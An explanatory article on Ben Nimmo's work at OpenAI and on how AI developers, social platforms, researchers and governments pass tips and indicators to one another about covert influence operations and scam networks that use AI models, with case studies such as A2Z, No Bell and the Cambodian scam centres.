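# Ben Nimmo on threat sharing between AI developers, platforms, researchers and governments

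## Who Ben Nimmo is, and why he says no one team sees a whole operation

Ben Nimmo is an English investigator of influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who runs them. Since February 2024 he has worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, where he is principal investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team. He came to the subject from medieval literature and journalism. According to an October 2024 profile in the Sun Journal, he reported from the Baltic states for the German news agency Deutsche Presse-Agentur, became a NATO press officer in 2011 and began to study influence operations full time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He then co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that studies social media. There,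 in 2019, he exposed a pro-China network of fake accounts that he named Spamouflage. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat intelligence. He has therefore investigated influence operations first with public information alone, then from inside a social media company, and now from inside an AI developer.

Nimmo argues that covert operations are spread over so many services that no single company sees the whole of one, so AI developers, social platforms, researchers and governments must share what they find with one another. In a 2023 paper, he and Eric Hutchins wrote that no investigative team has "a monopoly on insights into online operations".

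### The parts of an operation

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives OpenAI's current definition of a covert influence operation, which covers deception about what the operators want as well as who they are. For this, operators need accounts, content, a means of distribution and an audience, which are usually on different companies' services. Opening a social media account takes an internet connection and usually an email address or phone number, so an internet provider and an email company hold the first traces. A website needs a host. An AI model may write the text, the posts may appear on several social networks, and the intended readers may see the story elsewhere, such as in a newspaper.

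Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news outlets, is spread out in this way. Its operators used OpenAI's models to translate Russian articles into English and French and to turn website articles into Facebook posts, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). OpenAI could see the translation, Meta could see the accounts that posted on Facebook, and the companies that hosted the imitation sites had the customer records.

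Nimmo considers distribution the most important part of an operation. He told NPR in May 2024, in remarks carried by Michigan Public, that operators can generate content but will struggle without "distribution systems to land it in front of people" in a credible way. He later told EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on foreign disinformation, that a convincing AI-written article reaches no one without a distribution network. If he is right, an AI developer that catches an operator writing propaganda has found a part of the operation that matters less to its success than distribution does, and must look at other companies' services to learn whether anyone read it.

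### Ten phases and a common vocabulary

In computer security, a "kill chain" is a list of the steps in an attack, which defenders use to find where they can stop it. Hutchins co-wrote the best-known one, a seven-stage model of computer intrusion, at the defence company Lockheed Martin in 2011. By 2023 he was an investigator on Meta's influence operations team and Nimmo was the company's global threat intelligence lead, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Develops New Kill Chain Thesis*. In March of that year the two published a new model, the Online Operations Kill Chain, through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

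In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), Nimmo and Hutchins criticised existing models on two counts. Investigators lacked a shared vocabulary. Some used "exploitation" to mean running unauthorised code on a victim's computer, while others used it to mean amplifying a campaign with bots and trolls. Each model also dealt mainly with one kind of abuse, but operators combine several. In 2016 Russian military intelligence used hacking, social media accounts, articles by invented journalists and leaks through a third party. A team that studied this operation only as hacking, or only as propaganda, would have missed much of it.

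Their own model has ten phases, which they illustrate with cases already on the public record.

| Phase | What the operator does | A case from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Obtains accounts, addresses, websites, malware or premises | The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", rented offices in Saint Petersburg in 2013 |
| 2. Disguising assets | Makes them look authentic | Iranian hackers posed as recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor |
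| 3. Gathering information | Researches targets and audiences | The Internet Research Agency tracked the size and activity of American social media groups |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Organises the people or the automation | An anti-vaccine network in France and Italy trained harassers on Telegram |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Tries out what gets through | Russian military intelligence sent trial phishing emails in 2016 |
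| 6. Evading detection | Keeps sidestepping the defences | The anti-vaccine network wrote "vaxcin" for the French "vaccin" |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posts without aiming at any audience | A Russian operation put a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Puts material before chosen people | The Internet Research Agency bought advertisements in 2015 and 2016 |
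| 9. Compromising assets | Breaks into accounts or systems | The Ghostwriter operation reached social media accounts through hacked email |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Survives exposure and removal | Spamouflage gave a removed persona's name and picture to other accounts |

Operators can skip phases, and the model leaves out what investigators can only guess at, such as strategic goals. Most earlier chains began with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins added two phases before it, because someone who researches targets on social media already needs an internet address, an email address and an account, and has probably disguised them. They concede that many defenders will never be able to observe those first steps.

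The chain has three uses, which the paper illustrates with one hypothetical case. The first is analysing a single operation. Suppose its operators register fake accounts with an obscure email domain, give them profile pictures from StyleGAN 2, an AI face generator, and spam links to state media. The domain belongs to phase 1, the faces to phase 2 and the links to phase 7. A team that searches for accounts with both that domain and StyleGAN 2 faces may catch the next batch before they post anything.

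The second use is to compare operations. The team searches its records of other cases and finds StyleGAN faces in espionage, harassment and spam networks, but the email domain in none of them. A detector for the faces would therefore be more useful than one for the domain. Nimmo recalled in a public talk, available as OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), that the eyes in faces from this family of generators always sat in the same place, whichever way the head was turned, and that one of his colleagues built a tool to find such faces at scale.

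Then the team shares its analysis with other technology companies that have their own investigators, with law enforcement, and with open-source researchers, who work only from publicly available information. Each looks for the same domain and the same kind of face in the information it can access. Together they may find things the first team could not, such as IP addresses, the same invented persona on a blog or another platform, or a piece of malware. Details like these, which help others find the same operation, are called indicators, and every team can use them in its own searches. The case is invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't prove that the exchange works in practice.

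### "Seeing and Sharing"

In a box in their paper titled "Seeing and Sharing", Nimmo and Hutchins write that social media companies and other technology providers tend to have a steadier view of an operation's infrastructure, while open-source researchers tend to have a steadier view of its behaviour across many platforms. They caution against overstating this division, since public sources sometimes expose a good deal of infrastructure and two platforms may see quite different technical traces of the same operators. No team, they write, "whether platform, government, or open-source", has a monopoly on insights.

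Their own case studies support their argument better than the hypothetical does, because prosecutors, platforms, researchers and victims each held part of the evidence. For the 2016 theft and leaking of emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, they took details that would normally stay private, such as server leases and financial transactions, from US Justice Department documents. The publishing record of "Alice Donovan", a journalist the Russian operators had invented, came from an investigation by the magazine CounterPunch. For PeaceData, a fake news outlet that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, they drew on announcements by Facebook and Twitter, a Graphika report and what duped freelance writers told the press.

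Nimmo and Hutchins also explain in the box that small details are worth passing on because a clue that seems minor to the investigators who found it may be what others are missing in their own case. An indicator's value depends on what the recipient already has. An email company has little reason to investigate a run of new addresses, but a platform that has just found some of them behind a cluster of fake accounts does, and it may learn from the email company about others in the run that have not yet been used. One of Nimmo's earlier cases shows how slight such a clue can be. According to the Sun Journal, he noticed that the biographies of some pro-China accounts contained odd strings of text, one of which mentioned Van Helsing, and realised that the operator had filled the profiles with passages from an e-book of *Dracula*. Once somebody has recognised the source, anyone can search for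 other profiles that use text from the novel.

For the same reason, Nimmo and Hutchins want each team that shares an indicator to include its assessment of how the indicator fits into the operation. Privacy law and sharing agreements limit what can leave a company, so the two envisage companies sharing IP addresses with industry peers and descriptions of behaviour with the public. When Meta disrupted a Chinese operation in late 2021, for instance, it could tell the public about the distinctive pairs of links the accounts posted.

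### Where AI developers fit

The 2023 paper came from Meta and treated AI mainly as a source of fake faces. Nimmo's move to OpenAI raised the question of what a company that makes language models could add. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, answered briefly: "Threat actors work across the internet. So do we." It also acknowledged that OpenAI's investigations had depended on years of detailed reporting by platforms and open-source researchers.

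Nimmo and his colleague Michael Flossman gave a longer answer that October, in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). They reported that operators most often used OpenAI's models in the middle of their work. By then the operators had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but had not yet released finished posts or malware. Email and internet providers are therefore "upstream" of an AI developer, and social networks and other distribution platforms are "downstream". One operation, which OpenAI called A2Z and which focused on Azerbaijan and its neighbours, used the models to write biographies for its fake accounts. That is phase 2 of the kill chain, and a social network would normally see only the result.

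Nimmo and Flossman argued that an AI developer in this middle position can complement what the others see and can sometimes connect activity that had looked unrelated, as with an Iranian operation that Microsoft and Meta each knew part of. They added that the developer must first have built the means to detect and investigate abuse, and that its insights can strengthen other companies' defences but "cannot replace them".

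OpenAI has since repeated the point in its own name. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), the company wrote that "no one entity has a monopoly on detection", which is close to the phrase from the Carnegie paper, and added hosting companies and software developers to the upstream firms that should hear from AI developers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), it added that AI is only one part of the ecosystem and that OpenAI "is only one part of the world of AI", and it welcomed recent threat reports by Google and Anthropic for filling in more of the picture. The upstream and downstream scheme had treated AI companies as a single position, but some operators use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation's AI use.

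An AI developer sometimes sees more than the scheme suggests. The June report describes "Sneer Review", a network of likely Chinese origin whose users had ChatGPT write both their social media comments and what appeared to be an internal performance review, with timelines, target platforms and instructions for maintaining accounts. A social network would not normally see such a document. OpenAI found that the network's public behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review, which makes the review more credible than an operator's boast.

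One company can also do a lot by itself. Nimmo and Hutchins said that breaking any single link disrupts at least part of an operation. After OpenAI cut off A2Z in June 2024, the social media accounts it had traced to the operation stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. But OpenAI could report this only for the accounts it had identified. The argument for sharing is that a company may miss other accounts and that operators may come back.

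### Measuring reach

An AI developer most needs other people's evidence when judging how far an operation has spread. OpenAI rates that spread on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised at Graphika before the 2020 US election and which runs from Category 1, the lowest, to Category 6. In OpenAI's reports, Category 1 means activity on one platform with no significant audience. Category 2 means limited reach, such as drawing in some real people on one platform, or posting on several with little sign that real people took the material up. Category 3 means engagement on more than one platform, and Category 4 means the operation has broken out into mainstream media.

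Sneer Review illustrates the difficulty. Its two TikTok videos had about 25,000 likes in total, and its main X account typically drew around 10,000 views per post. TikTok displayed 199 comments under one of the videos, and OpenAI had seen the network generate 220, so the operators probably posted most of the visible comments themselves. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3 if the likes and views were genuine, and said it would lower the rating if they were fake. TikTok and X are much better placed than OpenAI to find out whether they were.

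Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, has a different worry about such ratings. He told the Sun Journal that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and has incentives to play down the impact of its products. That is a reason to want the platforms' figures as well as OpenAI's. Low ratings are not guaranteed, either. Nimmo warned in 2024 that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is watching. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian operation that had provoked a public response from a politician, the widest reach it had yet found, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

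### Operation "Fish Food"

A case from February 2026 shows how much an AI developer cannot see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X whose name means "fisherman". OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food" because the accounts supplied the network with content. Some of that content appeared under the Rybar brand, and some appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

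The main user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57. In late January 2026, the first tweet's account had over 600,000 followers and the second's had 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than AI authorship. The sample is small and the tweets were not identical, but AI authorship cannot explain the gap in views because the same model wrote all six from the same prompt. The result agrees with what Nimmo had been saying about distribution since 2024.

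OpenAI and the person who typed the prompt could see the prompt and the seven texts. Anyone who knew what to look for on X could see the six tweets, their view counts and the follower numbers, and OpenAI knew what to look for because it had the texts. X would hold the technical records of the six accounts, which might indicate whether one person ran them all. OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts, some of which also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. The accounts might have belonged to the operator, or to allies or customers who received the text some other way. The seventh text may never have been posted, or may have been posted somewhere OpenAI did not find.

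OpenAI could see even less of other parts of the operation. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large in-person events. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI could read these plans but found no activity in Africa that matched them. People in the countries concerned would be more likely to notice such activity. Open-source researchers had also linked Rybar to REST Media, a news outlet that the user promoted. OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because its content had spread widely across social media but, as far as the company could see, mainstream news outlets had not taken it up. The case study supports Nimmo's account of how little one company sees, but OpenAI mentions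 no exchange with X or Telegram in it, so it doesn't show how much more the companies would have learned together.

### What Nimmo has said since

Nimmo described the same limits in October 2025, when the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto interviewed him for the OpenAI Forum, the company's series of public events. One of his examples was a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help planning a system to monitor the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. As Nimmo remembered it, the system would match plane and train bookings against lists of people of interest. OpenAI saw the user drafting the plan but found no sign that anyone was using its models to carry it out. "Because of where we sit," Nimmo said, the company had no evidence of whether anybody ever built or deployed the system. He compared such glimpses to somebody briefly shining a flashlight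 on a set of activity.

In the same conversation, he treated sharing as part of disruption. He explained that OpenAI bans the operators from its models, then shares and publishes information about them so that "other people in other places" can understand and expose them too. It also uses what it has learned to adjust its detection and model training.

Nimmo made his most direct statement on the subject in the interview with EUvsDisinfo, which the Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake had reposted by February 2026. He said that sharing findings across platforms "is essential", citing a scam network that OpenAI and Meta had investigated in turn. He also said that the greatest change of the past decade had been among the defenders. Very few people worked on influence operations in 2014, but there are now many investigative teams, some of them at AI companies. Asked what governments, researchers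 and AI companies should focus on over the next five years, he named clear reporting, accurate risk assessment, measuring impact and "structured information sharing".

He did not say in the interview what the structure should be, but his paper with Hutchins offers one. Every team describes an operation using the same ten phases and adjusts the detail to the recipient. An industry team that hunts accounts would get precise identifiers to search for, while a regulator would get the patterns of behaviour that persist after those accounts are gone.

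## Tips passed between OpenAI and other companies

### How a tip works

A tip starts with information that one company has and another lacks. An AI developer has the prompts a user typed, the text or images the model returned, and account records such as the user's email and IP addresses. Suppose its investigators find that a user has used the model to write thirty comments praising an election candidate. They search the public internet for the same wording and find twelve of the comments on a social network. They can then give the network's investigators the names of the accounts that posted the twelve, the wording of the other eighteen, any websites the user mentioned, and their view of who is responsible.

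The network's investigators compare all this with their own records. They may use the wording to find more posts, and through those posts, more accounts. They can also check whether accounts share non-public details, such as an IP address or phone number, which can help them find accounts whose posts a person wrote without AI. A match is only a reason to look closer, because people copy one another's posts and a whole office may use one IP address. The investigators ban the accounts they judge to be part of the operation. If they send the AI developer the email addresses behind the new accounts, the developer can search for those addresses among its own users and repeat the process.

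How much a company shares depends on who will read it. Nimmo and Hutchins explain that investigators inside a company can record the exact combination of IP address, email domain, malware type and posting pattern that distinguishes an operation. Privacy rules and sharing agreements prevent them from sharing some of this detail outside the company. An IP address or email address can identify a person, who may be a bystander or the victim of a hack, and it cannot be withdrawn once published. Describing behaviour carries much less of that risk. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI disclosed that the users behind one surveillance project prompted in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese business hours, but it did not identify their accounts. OpenAI therefore often reports publicly that it sent indicators to its peers, but seldom specifies which ones.

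### Tips OpenAI sent

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), the company's first report on the subject, covers five operations. Two were Russian: Doppelganger, and a network OpenAI named Bad Grammar, which posted comments on Telegram. The others were the Chinese network Spamouflage, the Iranian group International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), and Zero Zeno, OpenAI's name for the work of the Israeli company STOIC. Other investigators had already exposed all of them except Bad Grammar. OpenAI banned the accounts and said it was sharing "detailed threat indicators" with industry peers. It also published the names of websites connected with the operations for open-source researchers, indexed by the phases of the kill chain.

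OpenAI did not disclose which companies received the private indicators, how many it sent or whether anyone found anything with them. It had seen the operations' posts on Telegram, X, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and many smaller sites, so the owners of those services were the obvious recipients, but OpenAI named none of them as recipients in the accompanying announcement. The May disclosures are evidence that the company shares indicators, but readers can't judge from them whether the sharing works.

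In November 2024 OpenAI acted against "Empowering Ghana", a supposed youth initiative that supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia in Ghana's presidential election. Its operators had ChatGPT write comments in sets of 30, then posted them under the initiative's own social media posts to make it look popular. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the vote and shared information with industry peers. The initiative nevertheless seems to have kept publishing on its website and social media accounts until 8 December, the day after the election, and OpenAI could still count the followers of its X account and YouTube channel in mid-January. OpenAI doesn't say why. The information may have arrived late, or the platforms, which were not obliged to act on it, may have looked and decided that they had too little reason to do so.

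### The Cambodian scam network

The most detailed exchange on record concerns a romance and investment scam of the type often called "pig butchering". The scammer poses as a possible partner, wins the target's trust and then urges them to put more and more money into a fake investment. In late 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be in Cambodia and were working on such a scam.

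According to OpenAI, these scammers posted comments on Facebook, X and Instagram from accounts that used photographs of young women, at least some of them copied from real models or influencers. They usually replied to men who seemed to be over 40, often in the medical professions, and strongly preferred posts about golf. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate the target's Japanese or English into Chinese and their own replies back. OpenAI could therefore read both sides of many conversations, from the first question about golf, through the move to a private messaging app, to the excuses when a victim tried to withdraw the "profits". Some conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether the money had changed hands.

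After the bans, OpenAI sent its findings to industry peers. Meta wrote in *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) that information from OpenAI had prompted its investigation, and that it had disrupted activity apparently from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia, which targeted people in Japanese and Chinese. This case is much better evidence than the May indicators because both OpenAI and Meta have publicly described the tip.

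The evidence that Meta reported back to OpenAI is weaker. Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that Meta looked into connected accounts on Facebook, located scam centres in Cambodia and reported its findings to OpenAI, making further disruption possible. Meta wrote that it had shared threat information about the scam centres to help further investigations across the internet, but did not say that any of it went to OpenAI. OpenAI's February 2025 report also does not mention a reply from Meta about the romance scam.

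Another case in that report might be the further disruption Nimmo had in mind. Acting on a tip from Meta, OpenAI banned accounts, also apparently in Cambodia, that were translating between Urdu and English for a "task scam". A "recruiter" offered easy online work writing five-star reviews, a "mentor" trained the victim on Telegram, and the victim then had to pay an "activation fee" to collect the supposed earnings. OpenAI doesn't connect this group with the romance scammers, and the two groups used different languages and methods.

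It is hard to tell how much difference the exchange made. Meta reported removing more than two million accounts linked to scam centres in five countries during 2024, but did not say how many it found through OpenAI. Meta also gave Nimmo's reason for sharing, and added that scam syndicates deliberately spread their work across many platforms and countries so that no single defender sees much of it.

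### Tips OpenAI received

OpenAI noted how it found the activity in each of the eleven case studies in its October 2024 report. It found four through its own investigations and seven with outside help. Private tips led to three of those seven, all hacking groups, and published reports or research led to the other four. The eleven cases are a sample from more than 20 disruptions that year, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

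One of the private tips concerned SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based hacking group. In May 2024, what OpenAI calls "a credible source" warned that its security team had seen the group emailing OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the malicious file inside would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while malware running in the background gave the hackers control of the computer. OpenAI's existing defences had already kept the emails out of work inboxes. The tip was more useful because it led OpenAI's investigators to ChatGPT accounts that shared infrastructure with the emails. The accounts' users were researching software vulnerabilities and debugging code, and the investigators banned the accounts.

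OpenAI has not named the source. It thanked Proofpoint, an email security company, for a picture of one of the emails, but that doesn't establish who sent the tip. OpenAI relied on the source for the attribution as well as the tip, writing that the accounts likely belonged to SweetSpecter "based on an assessment from a credible source". It attributed accounts to two Iranian hacking groups, CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817, on the same basis. Nimmo and Hutchins recommend sharing assessments together with indicators, but if an assessment is wrong, the recipient may repeat the mistake, and outsiders cannot check the work of an anonymous source.

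A tip about North Korean hackers had the most concrete result. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that "a trusted industry partner" had led it to accounts potentially associated with two North Korean groups. While one user was debugging code, OpenAI saw web addresses from which the hackers could deliver malicious programs that security companies did not appear to know about. Removing identifying details from the addresses allowed OpenAI to share them well beyond its peers, by submitting them to an online scanning service for the security community to use. Several security companies now reliably detect the programs.

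### Public reports as leads

A lead can come from a public report. In August 2024 Microsoft published the names of websites that it attributed to STORM-2035, an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used the report to look for related activity on ChatGPT and found users who wrote articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative. They also wrote comments for more than a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account, whose fake owner supported Scottish independence.

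OpenAI shared this with its peers, and Meta then publicly confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian campaign targeting people in Scotland, which Meta had already disrupted. Nobody had publicly linked that campaign to STORM-2035 before. OpenAI dates the campaign to 2021 in one passage and Meta's disruption of it to December 2022 in another. Nimmo and Hutchins mention a late-2021 Iranian operation about Scottish independence, which fits the earlier date.

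This case supports Nimmo's argument better than most because the connection depended on three companies. Microsoft had identified websites, OpenAI could see that the people writing for them also wrote for social media accounts, and Meta could recognise one of those accounts from an old case. OpenAI similarly found the Russian operation "Stop News" from indicators in one of Meta's quarterly threat reports, then sent its own indicators to distribution platforms and the authorities.

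Operators read public reports too. One STORM-2035 user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations were more effective than Russia's or China's. The operation continued after the exposure. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), the company banned the operators again the following year, when they were writing short comments in English and Spanish for X accounts that posed as local residents.

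### From Facebook Pages to "Dr Manuel Godsin"

OpenAI's investigation of operation "No Bell", which it described in February 2026, began with a lead from Meta. On Facebook, the operation used Pages that posed as local news outlets in Kenya, Angola, Ghana, South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. The administrator locations Facebook showed for a few of these Pages included Russia and Ukraine. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Meta banned the Pages.

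OpenAI's investigation led to a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user had written material for them. The user mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted in edits and instructions in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager. Besides social media posts, the user was writing long commentary articles that appeared on African news websites. These generally praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user said the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI named the operation after that article.

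Many of the articles carried the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and worked for an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI's investigators searched Norway's national research database and the university's library and found no mention of him. The photograph of Godsin in web articles also appeared on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The investigators found 53 articles under Godsin's name but no credible evidence that he exists. They did not claim that ChatGPT had written all 53.

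OpenAI placed No Bell towards the low end of Category 4 on the Breakout Scale because real news websites had published its articles. The operation would have looked like a failure from its Facebook Pages alone. One of them had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. Without the ChatGPT account, an investigator looking at the Pages would have had much less reason to connect them with Godsin.

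OpenAI did not disclose what Meta's lead contained, whether Meta removed the Pages before or after sending it, or what Meta learned in return. It also did not mention any warning to the editors who had published Godsin, although their websites gave the operation most of its reach.

### Later cases in 2026

A lead from the messaging service WhatsApp led to another Cambodian case, which OpenAI made public in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near the border city of Poipet, whose members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. OpenAI found signs of human trafficking in the scammers' internal writing. Some of them also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts and sent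 further indicators to industry partners and the authorities, but it has not reported what the recipients did with them.

Other reports that summer show no sign of an exchange. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that produced posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't mention giving or receiving a tip, and X appears to have suspended one set of connected accounts without help. One group had also asked ChatGPT to polish a work report about Facebook, which included plans for backup accounts and for keeping accounts separate so that the platform would not notice any coordination. The document would clearly be useful to Meta, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it shared it.

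In August, OpenAI disrupted a Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. SC Media UK's *OpenAI disrupts Russian-linked AI influence campaign targeting Western audiences* does not mention a tip between companies, but it is a short news item and may have left one out.

In these cases, every private tip whose sender OpenAI named came from Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp. Nimmo came to OpenAI from Meta, and investigators who know one another may share tips more readily.

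| Case | Who tipped whom | What the sender shared | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five influence operations, May 2024 | OpenAI to unnamed peers | "Detailed threat indicators" | OpenAI has reported no results |
| SweetSpecter, May 2024 | Unnamed source to OpenAI | Sightings of malicious emails to OpenAI staff | OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure |
| STORM-2035, August 2024 | Microsoft to everyone, in a public report; then OpenAI to peers | Websites; then social media activity | OpenAI banned accounts; Meta linked one Instagram account to an older campaign |
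| Romance scam, late 2024 | OpenAI to peers, including Meta | Findings about the scammers' use of ChatGPT | Meta disrupted activity from a new compound and, according to Nimmo, sent findings back |
| Empowering Ghana, November 2024 | OpenAI to unnamed peers | Unspecified information | The operation apparently kept posting until the day after the election |
| North Korean hackers, reported February 2025 | Unnamed industry partner to OpenAI | An unspecified tip | OpenAI found malware addresses; several security companies now detect the programs |
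| Task scam, reported February 2025 | Meta to OpenAI | An unspecified tip | OpenAI banned a group of accounts |
| No Bell, reported February 2026 | Meta to OpenAI | An unspecified lead | OpenAI banned one account and connected the Pages with articles on news sites |
| Poipet scams, reported July 2026 | WhatsApp to OpenAI | An unspecified lead | OpenAI banned the network and sent indicators to partners and authorities |

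## What AI developers can tell one another when operators change models

When an AI developer bans an operator, the operator keeps its fake accounts, websites and email addresses, and can often generate its next batch of comments with another company's model. The first developer can no longer follow the operation, because it saw the operation only through the prompts. The next developer can read the new prompts but not the old ones, and the operator looks like any other new customer.

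An operator's prompts to a new model may reveal little. OpenAI's October 2025 report, which Nimmo co-wrote, describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single requests. When a user banned by one developer moves to another, the new developer has hardly any behaviour to study, so a tip from the first developer, which has plenty, could help.

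### A2Z

A2Z is the best-known example of an operator changing models. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes how the operators connected their own software to OpenAI's models. They used the models to analyse other people's posts and to draft and proofread replies in many languages, which they then posted on X and Facebook. OpenAI found about 150 matching accounts and thought there were probably hundreds. The accounts praised Azerbaijan, promoted the United Arab Emirates to investors and took various sides in European and American politics, which suggested a commercial operation with several clients. Hardly anyone followed them, and the largest following OpenAI found on X was 222.

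OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024 and shared information with industry peers. Because the operators used AI at so many steps, the ban broke many links in the kill chain at once. Nimmo said in his October 2025 OpenAI Forum interview that he thought they had tried to come back a couple of times and that OpenAI had stopped them again. Their social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks, as he recalled, and some resumed posting in late August.

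Nimmo said that OpenAI's models were no longer generating the content. The 2024 case study gives a more cautious account of whether AI was involved. Only a few of the new posts showed signs of AI, and those had not come from OpenAI's models. People may have written the rest.

The next evidence came from a competitor, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona that had its own politics. The operator used Claude to write replies and to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. It also used Claude to write prompts for image-generation tools and evaluate the pictures, so it was probably using at least one other model at the same time. The clients were all outside the United States and had different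 aims. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the narratives were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that any state was involved.

A2Z and the operation Anthropic exposed were on the same two platforms, promoted similar mixtures of causes and looked commercial, but plenty of operations for hire would fit that description. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that both were linked to the same actor, but did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's summary of the case does not mention A2Z or OpenAI, or give the date when the operator began using Claude. The operator could have been using both companies' models all along. Nimmo was therefore making an inference when he said that it went to Anthropic after OpenAI banned it, and he presented this as what the case "looks like".

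OpenAI credits Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection, meaning a published report that anyone could read. Neither company has documented a private tip about A2Z, though Anthropic may have been among the unnamed peers that heard from OpenAI in 2024. About ten months passed between OpenAI's ban and Anthropic's report. A list of the 150 social media accounts might have shortened that time, because Anthropic could have searched for their names and biographies in the material the operator sent to Claude. As of October 2025, Nimmo did not know where the operator had gone after Anthropic's ban, saying, "We don't have eyes on that."

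### A private tip about Kenya

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, documents a private tip from one AI developer to another. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after "a tip shared by OpenAI about recidivist activity on their platform", meaning that OpenAI had seen banned users return and warned a competitor about them.

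Anthropic's investigators found one person using Claude to produce political posts in batches of exactly 50. The user supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised Kenya's energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same user advertised shops with the same template, including a link in every fifth post. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, then built a way to detect the user's habits.

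Those habits are useful because an operator may keep them when switching models. A banned user can easily get a new email address but may still ask for 50 posts at a time with a link in every fifth. Neither company has disclosed what the tip contained, so it is unclear whether OpenAI described such habits or sent account details.

The operation was minor, and Anthropic put it in Category 1 on the Breakout Scale. Such tips may also be rare, since Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for the Malaysian, Russian, Iranian and Bangladeshi operations in the same report. Still, the Kenyan case is better evidence for private sharing between AI developers than A2Z is, because the company that received the tip has confirmed who sent it and what it led to.

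### Dividing the work between models

An operator can start using a second model before being banned from the first. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first banned in 2024, returned the following year and used ChatGPT for one part of its video production. According to OpenAI's October 2025 report, the operators pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a video script. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each, and then had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French. The finished videos praised Russia's role in Africa. Other videos featured an AI-generated newsreader.

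OpenAI could not establish which company's tool had made the videos, but Nimmo said that by every test his team could apply, it was not one of OpenAI's. A developer can often rule out its own models this way. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI ran pictures from the Iranian operation STORM-2035 through a classifier that recognises the output of DALL·E 3, its image generator, and concluded that its services had not made them. Such a test does not show which other company's tool was used. If OpenAI sent the Stop News prompts to the companies that make video generators, each could search its own records for the same words. OpenAI does not report doing this.

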